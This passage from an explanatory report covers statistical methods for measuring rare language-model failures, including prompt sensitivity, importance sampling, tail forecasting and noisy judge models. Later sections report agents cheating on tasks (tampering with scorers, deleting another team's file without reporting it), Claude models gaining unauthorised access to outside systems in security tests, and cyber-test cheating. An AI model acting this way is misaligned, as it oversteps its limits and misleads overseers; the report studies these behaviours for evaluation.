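GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever gave both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt would reveal almost nothing about its failures, and finding them requires trying different wordings. GPT-6 Luna got some prompts wrong every time and others only some of the time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from prompts it got wrong in only some runs.

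A model that fails one prompt in a group usually doesn't lack the skill that the group tests. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure, the model failed just one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt got 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three got 11 combined. A company that switched to another model would still often get wrong answers to such a prompt.

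These failure rates are higher than ordinary easy questions would produce, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misinterpreting pictures, so the results are less informative about text-only work.

Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. That figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved. They didn't give people the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

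### Requests that arrive over several messages

Users often begin with a vague request and add details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects results. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and elementary maths, and split each one into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times.

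Performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the complete instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept an average of 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. Some smaller models kept only 86% to 92%.

Most of the loss came from greater variation between runs. The researchers measured a model's best results by the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best results fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to an average gap of about 50 points out of 100. Four of the six tasks scored each result as either right or wrong. On those tasks, an average gap of 50 points means that about half of the instructions had clearly mixed results. It does not mean that a bad run was half as good as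 a good one.

The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then build on their own mistakes. This resembles the forks in the previous section, where one early choice changes the rest of an output. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points for the two models tested. Restating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 93% when given the complete instruction at the start.

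The true losses may be larger. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues explain that they scored each conversation by its best attempt, so a model that gave the right answer early lost no credit for making it worse later. Their simulated user also never changed its mind.

Later studies found the same pattern:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with five models and scored only the final answer. All five did worse when the request arrived in pieces, with losses from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss.
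- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. The retrieval method with the best score on complete requests lost the most when the request arrived in pieces.
- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 by the second follow-up, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

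Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored right or wrong, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these changes would have happened on a second attempt even with the original replies in place. Removing the earlier replies helped a lot when the task was to call software tools, but it made coding worse, probably because some of those replies contained useful work.

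### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Newer models generally do better on these tests, but the improvement is uneven. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the 16-answer score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers chose the questions before any of these models came out, so their choice is unlikely to explain the gains.

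Progress on requests that arrive in pieces has been slower. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, when Laban's team repeated its test on newer models, the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. Some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training aimed at the problem may help more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), such training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on split requests from 45% to 72%.

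Larger models also seem to handle some kinds of rewording better. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that larger models and models with additional training on example answers were less sensitive to wording. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. However, they measured changes inside the models, which can be large even when the output stays the same. In the results of Romanou and colleagues, typos and similar changes still lowered every model's score by at least 6 points, regardless of size.

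More reasoning before answering helps much more with text than with pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score on maths and rule-following questions was 55% at low reasoning effort and 98% at high effort. On vision questions, it was 67% at low effort and 70% at high effort.

None of this shows whether rare, severe failures now depend less on wording. Average accuracy could become very stable while a few wordings remained dangerous. Angell and colleagues measured how such failures depend on wording, but only for small models that are no longer current.

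### People also respond to how a question is framed

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. Of those told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. A change in description can reverse the majority's choice even when the outcomes are the same.

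Models can show effects of a similar size. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4% to 69%. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), a paraphrase in Twi, a Ghanaian language, cut the rate at which a small Qwen model picked a target answer from 71% to 4%. By contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 33 models gave broadly similar political answers under several versions of the instructions.

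Few studies have given people and models the same reworded questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' advice depended on whether a question was framed for a "yes" or a "no", while people showed no such bias. People often prefer inaction to action, but the models preferred it more strongly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and also surveyed students, but the survey was exploratory. The effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses varied with the model, the scenario and the wording, so a company can't assume that results for one model apply to another.

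Human answers are also much more stable on some subjects than on others. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's scores on reworded personality questionnaires agreed closely, at 0.88 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People know roughly how outgoing they are before anyone asks, but many have no settled view on a gamble with 600 lives. If that explains the difference, rewording should change an experienced clerk's answers less on routine work than on unfamiliar judgments.

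Because people remember questions they have already answered, researchers often give each version of a question to a different group. This shows how much the average answer changes, but not how many individuals would have changed their answer. A company can measure a model's prompt sensitivity for each request separately by giving it every version of that request.

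## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The tests in the last two sections count failures, so they are of little use when none appear. A test will probably find none when failures are as rare as the wrong deletions in the first section, where the limit was about one in 36 million. A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and researchers have found ways to estimate rates far below what ordinary testing can measure.

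### What a clean test proves

Suppose every request has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

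Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with 300 clean trials bounds the failure rate at 1%, and bounding it at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Confirming that the limit on deletions is met would take 108 million clean trials, almost 30 years of requests for a company that handles 10,000 a day.

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, which could be zero or just below the bound. The test is also hard to pass. A model that fails once in 30,000 requests on average is three times better than a limit of one in 10,000, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A company should therefore plan a test that allows a few failures. The 95% bound is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two, so a test of 63,000 requests can have two failures and still support a limit of one in 10,000.

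Measuring a rate takes many more trials than bounding it. If ten runs in 10,000 fail, the 95% confidence interval goes from about 0.5 to 1.8 failures per 1,000 runs. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this would take about 100 billion runs for a failure that occurs once in a billion.

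### What breaks the rule of three

The rule assumes independent trials. Suppose a company runs 300 requests 100 times each and sees no failures in 30,000 runs. If every request carries the same small risk, all the runs count and the bound is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. But if each request either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The company doesn't know which case it is in, so it should use 30,000 different requests with one run each. Requests generated from a single template may behave like repeats of one request.

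The rule also fails when a repaired model is retested on the same requests. If a test of 30,000 requests reveals three failures, and the same requests run cleanly after the supplier fixes them, the second result mainly shows that the repairs worked on those requests. The company needs new requests to bound the repaired model's failure rate. A model update causes a similar problem, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

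Finally, the rule covers only the kinds of request in the test. If a share w of real requests belongs to kinds that the test omitted, the model could in principle fail on all of them, so the bound becomes

$$w + (1-w)\,\frac{3}{n}$$

If 0.5% of customers write in Polish and every test request is in English, no number of tests without a failure can lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate below 0.5%. A company will usually assume that the model does nearly as well in Polish, but then the bound depends on that assumption as well as on the test.

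### What 10,000 answers to one request reveal

Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, without any tricks to get around the models' training. They took one answer per request with greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

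| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The results show that a refusal in a test is often only the most likely of a model's possible answers. The last column doesn't mean that these models were often harmful, since a request with a query risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted there.

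Mistakes by the judge could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear in the last column even for a perfectly safe model. Angell and colleagues don't report how often this happened. But even if wrong flags explained all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, the judge would be flagging about one harmless answer in 50,000, and that error rate would explain only about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. So most of Llama's increase is probably real, provided the judge wrongly flags both models' answers about equally often.

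### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still misses failures much rarer than one in 10,000. Importance sampling finds more failures in fewer runs. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that fails often, samples answers from the copy, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for how much more likely the copy was to produce it. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of giving answer x and q(x) the copy's probability of giving the same answer. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the copy, the estimated failure rate is

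$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every failure the original can. How far off a single estimate may be depends on the copy.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a user describes a flawed business plan, and the original model gives a sycophantic answer once in 10,000 runs. Most of these answers praise the plan, and the others agree with a false claim in it. For simplicity, the example treats each kind as a single answer. The table shows two altered copies of the model, each sycophantic half the time.

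| Answer | Original | Copy A | Weight | Copy B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Agrees with the false claim | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00004 |

In 100 runs, copy A gives about 50 sycophantic answers, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Sampling the original directly would take about a million runs for the same precision.

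Copy B hardly ever praises the plan. There is a 90% chance that 100 runs include no praise, in which case the estimate is about 0.00002, five times too low. If praise appears once, the estimate is about 0.0008, eight times too high. The errors cancel over many repetitions, but a company that makes the estimate only once will probably get the low figure, and nothing in its 100 answers will suggest a problem.

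Angell and colleagues made their copies by activation steering. They recorded the numbers a model computes internally for answers with and without a trait, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers as it writes makes the trait more common. To keep a copy close to the original, they could blend its token probabilities with the original model's or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They then searched for the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

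They tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination, using two small models and 20 leading questions for each trait. One question was about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait. Across their experiments, it matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

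This saving is much smaller than the 10,000-fold saving with copy A, because real copies change the mix of failures as well as their frequency. The comparison also provides little evidence about probabilities below one in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to measure them. Nobody has used direct sampling to check estimates like the previous section's five in a trillion for Phi-4.

Importance sampling in this form also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because the tester has to alter the model and calculate the probability of each answer under both versions. A company that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to run the test. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents that take many steps.

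### Checking estimates against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues found a way to check estimates down to one in a billion. They defined a "failure" as the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. Because a model assigns a probability even to tokens that don't end up in the output, the researchers could add up the chances of the token first appearing at each step. Averaging this total over ordinary runs gives a precise probability even if the token appears in none of them. A company with access to token probabilities could do the same for an agent whose worst failures all begin with one specific command, though most failures can't be reduced to one token.

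The researchers then tested their own version of importance sampling, which retrains the copy's weights instead of steering it, on more than 300 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. The training makes the failure more likely but penalises the copy for moving away from the original. For single tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation used for training. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over events. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

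Yang and colleagues also warn about the problem with copy B. Testers usually check how uneven the weights in their sample are, but the sample can pass this check even when the copy has missed a whole category of failures, because failures that aren't in the sample have no weights.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model rather than altered copies. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method duplicates partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The researchers compared it with the method of Angell and colleagues on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each estimate and averaging five estimates.

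| Subject of the request | 10,000 direct samples | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

All the estimates are within a factor of 2.3 of the direct figures, which is accurate enough for most decisions about rare failures, but these failures are not very rare. In a test on a small story-writing model, where toxic stories had a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version of the new method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that chose which partial stories to duplicate by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

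An importance sampling estimate can also be too low if it reuses old samples after the definition of a failure has been broadened. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected for one toxicity threshold at a lower threshold, which made more stories count as failures. The true probability was 2.9 in 10,000, but the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 1.2 in 10,000 because its copy had been built to produce the original kind of failure. A company that broadens its definition should build a new copy and sample again.

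### A method that needs only the model's answers

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the model's weights, though the tester must be able to give the model a partly written answer to continue. The method starts with one answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It is more likely to keep the new version if that version is closer to the rare behaviour the tester is looking for. After many steps, the tester has a large sample of unusual answers and corrects mathematically for the way they were selected.

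The researchers tried this on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were very hard to read. In one extreme example, a character's name turned into the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. With about as much generated text as 4.2 million ordinary stories, the method could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. The researchers found that readability and the probability of a whole story both had "strongly non-Gaussian" (far from normal) distributions, which they link to each token's dependence on earlier ones.

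This is direct evidence that some properties of a language model's output don't follow a bell curve. But it comes from a tiny model, and the researchers didn't measure the distribution of readability in human-written stories. The method may also miss very rare events. When Yang and colleagues tried it on tokens with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Forecasting the riskiest request in a deployment

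The methods described so far estimate the risk of one request at a time. A deployment includes many requests that no test contained, and a few of them may account for most of the risk. Wu and Hilton studied an early version of this problem in 2024. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton used importance sampling on the inputs instead of the outputs to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most probable next token.

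Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small test. They first measure the query risk p of each test request, which is informative even if the request never produces a failure in the test. Then they convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher query risk gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that one request in n should exceed:

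$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Converting that score back gives a forecast of the highest query risk among n requests. The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has a query risk of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 10,000. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

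| Share of requests | Query risk of at least | −log p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 | Forecast |

If the linear trend continues, a company that found no query in testing with much more than a one in 10,000 chance of failing should expect a deployment of 100,000 requests to include a request that fails about once in 60 attempts.

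The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types as the sample grows. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with how a model's errors shrink with longer training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so the evidence for the method comes mostly from how accurate its forecasts are.

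The researchers tested it on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 requests. To save computation, they usually defined query risk as the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the highest ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the baseline. If the average error and the share within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. A company can't tell in advance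 whether its forecast will be within a factor of ten or among those that miss by far more.

The method did better on a more realistic measure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled actual answers and counted those with a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, though the largest deployment tested was only 10,000 requests.

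### Why the forecast can be too low

The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight far beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of request that will be riskiest in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail. The forecast is too low if very high scores are more common than the line predicts, or if a dangerous kind of request is missing from the test. For example, a kind that makes up one request in 5,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000 requests, but a deployment of 100,000 requests would include about 20.

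Chance, by contrast, usually makes the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of placing the test scores on the line makes the line rise too quickly on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates.

On real data, forecasts can be too low by a wider margin. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from real users and measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 others was about 60 times too low. That deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, whereas a real one can be thousands or millions of times larger.

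They propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line, which reduced the squared error of forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. Only a company that can train the model can do this. They also point out that importance sampling, unlike extrapolation, deliberately produces many failures, which is dangerous if the altered copy is an agent connected to real systems.

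A buyer that can measure query risks can check the forecast on its own requests. It can split them at random into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest risk in the large one, and repeat this with other splits. If the forecasts are often 100 times too low, the buyer shouldn't extrapolate further. If they are accurate, the extrapolation works for the requests it has, but a kind of request missing from both groups could still make the real risk much higher.

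### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

All of these methods need a way to decide which answers are failures. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{flagged rate} = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

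Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 requests, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. About three of every 30,000 answers are failures. The judge flags two or three of them, along with 300 acceptable answers, so the measured failure rate is about 1%, or 100 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same problem with posts that break a platform's rules. When violations are rare, the relative error is roughly f/θ, where f is the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged and θ is the true violation rate, so wrong flags matter much more than missed violations. Importance sampling doesn't correct this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, rightly or wrongly.

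If s and f are known, solving the equation for θ gives a corrected rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{s - f}$$

The correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If people check 1,000 acceptable answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten, the estimate of f is 1% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The corrected failure rate then has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, 40 times the rate the company wants to measure. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 acceptable answers and find no wrong flags to show that f is below one in 10,000.

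*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. A limit of α on the true failure rate becomes a limit of f + (s − f)α on the flagged rate. With the judge above, a limit of one failure in 10,000 becomes a flagged rate of 1.0079%, while the judge would flag 1% of answers from a model that never fails. Even if the company knew s and f exactly, it would need more than four million answers to distinguish these two rates reliably.

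Having people review every flagged answer usually takes less work. In the example, they would read about 300 answers instead of 30,000, and they could discard the wrong flags. Review doesn't recover the failures that the judge missed, but the company can adjust the rule of three to allow for them. If n answers contain no confirmed failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(sn), where s is the share of failures the judge catches.

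Some judges miss most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking agents that handle transactions caught only about 20% of the known failure patterns. With such a judge, 30,000 answers with no confirmed failures would support a bound of one in 2,000 rather than one in 10,000. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but the paper notes that this puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people also check some of the answers.

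To estimate s, a company needs known failures, which are hard to collect when failures are rare. An altered copy of the model, made for importance sampling, can produce hundreds. However, these may be more obvious than the original model's failures, which would make the judge look better than it is.

The company can detect some failures without a judging model. A program can compare the customer database before and after each run and list every deleted record, regardless of what the agent wrote about its work. If deletions are rare, people can then check whether each one was wrong.

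## Choosing between models by their failure rates

A company that can estimate one model's failure rate can do the same for several models and choose the one with the lowest rate. This is similar to hiring, and some of the same statistics apply. The main difference is that a company can run as many copies of a model as it likes, and every copy has the same faults.

### What changes when every worker is a copy

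Suppose a company employs 100 clerks. Ninety-nine of them make a serious mistake on 0.1% of requests and one does so on 10%, so the average is about 0.2%. Dismissing the careless clerk halves the average. Now suppose 100 copies of a model do the work, each with a failure rate of 0.2%. If one copy deletes a customer's records, replacing it with another copy doesn't lower the failure rate, because the new copy has the same output distribution for every request. In the earlier formula for replacing staff, q(h − r), h and r are both 1 for copies of one model, so the reduction in harm is zero. To lower the rate, the company has to change the model, its instructions or the software around it.

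Copying also makes very bad outcomes for the whole company more likely. Suppose every candidate, human or model, has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that ruins their work. Among 100 clerks hired independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, but only about a 0.3% chance that five or more do. With 100 copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of flawed workers is one in both cases, but the variance is 100 times larger for the copies, and the kurtosis is about 98, compared with 4 for the clerks. By this measure, a company's total losses can be much further from a normal distribution with a model than with people, even if the model is no more likely to be flawed than any one clerk.

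A company can test a model on far more requests than it could give a job applicant. A clerk who answers 50 requests a day would need almost four years to answer 47,000. If a model takes a minute per request, 100 copies can answer them all in about eight hours.

Developers can also search records on a scale that no employer could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four incidents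 and no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, but about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model probably had no chance to fail this way in them. The first scan covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, and the rate there was one incident per 47,000 runs. That second rate is more relevant to a buyer who plans to give an agent internet access, though it comes from security tests rather than office work.

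### How far models differ

Models can differ greatly in how often they misbehave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

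| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In these scenarios, replacing the worst model with the best would prevent almost 99% of the cheating. By comparison, replacing the worst 2% of Chicago police officers after probation would have prevented 2% of complaints.

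The differences near the top are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would give one as wide. If each scenario had only one variant, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheating run in 125. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether a model always cheats in one of them. A buyer whose work resembles that scenario needs the separate results, which Gray Swan publishes by environment.

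The ranking of models also depends on the kind of failure. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to this, according to Faisal, although the top seven models in the ranking for cheating were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company whose agents mostly read outside email might therefore choose a different model than a company whose agents work on its own files.

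Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers. The scenarios are invented, so the percentages don't predict how often a model would cheat in a particular office. An employer can look up how well a structured interview predicts job performance, and a buyer would need a similar figure for how well cheating in these scenarios predicts cheating at work.

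### How many runs a comparison needs

To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂, a company needs about this many runs of each model:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two constants are conventional. With 1.96, the test wrongly finds a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. With 0.84, it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time (80% power).

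| Failure rates | Runs per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 11,000 | 11 and 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.09% | 1.5 million | 1,490 and 1,340 |

If one model fails half as often as another and failures are rare, a test to tell them apart must be long enough for the worse model to fail about 47 times. If the worse model fails once in 36 million runs, the limit on wrong deletions in the first section, that would take about 1.7 billion runs of each model.

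A shorter test often fails to identify the better model. With 1,000 runs of each model and true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the better model has fewer failures only 47% of the time. The two tie 35% of the time, and the worse model has fewer failures 18% of the time.

Published rankings can also rest on differences this uncertain. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the counts. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs (14.1%), while GPT-5.5 had 54 (11.4%). If the runs were independent, two models equally likely to cheat would differ by at least this much about one time in five, and it would take about 2,300 runs of each to distinguish the two rates reliably. The difference between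 GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%) is much harder to attribute to chance.

Giving both models the same requests can greatly reduce the number needed to compare them. Only requests on which one model succeeds and the other fails help to separate them. If the 0.05% model fails only on requests that the 0.1% model also fails, about 16,000 requests are enough instead of 47,000. If the two fail on unrelated requests, the number needed is almost the same.

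### The apparent best of 20 models

Suppose a company tests 20 models on 300 requests each, and every model really fails 1% of the time. A given model has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of a clean test. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one of them has a clean test is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 63\%$$

The company would probably choose that model and might believe it had found an unusually safe one. Choosing it does no harm here, because all 20 are equally good, but in 300 new requests it will fail about three times on average.

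The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the failure rate of a model chosen before the test. If the company picks the best of 20 models after the test, it has to allow for the chance that any of them did well by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 models raises the bound to about 6/300, or 2%. A simpler solution is to use the first test only to choose finalists and then estimate their failure rates on new requests.

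Testing many models is still worthwhile when some are really better. If 19 models fail 1% of the time and one fails 0.1% of the time, choosing the model with the fewest failures, and breaking ties at random, finds the best one about half the time, compared with one time in 20 for a random choice.

A company that uses only one model can have the same problem. If it writes 20 versions of the instructions, tries each on the same 300 requests and keeps the best, the winning score will probably be better than that version's performance on new requests. The same is true of a developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a safety test.

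### Which failure rate to compare

The ranking of two models can also reverse as the tester samples more answers. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 answers per request.

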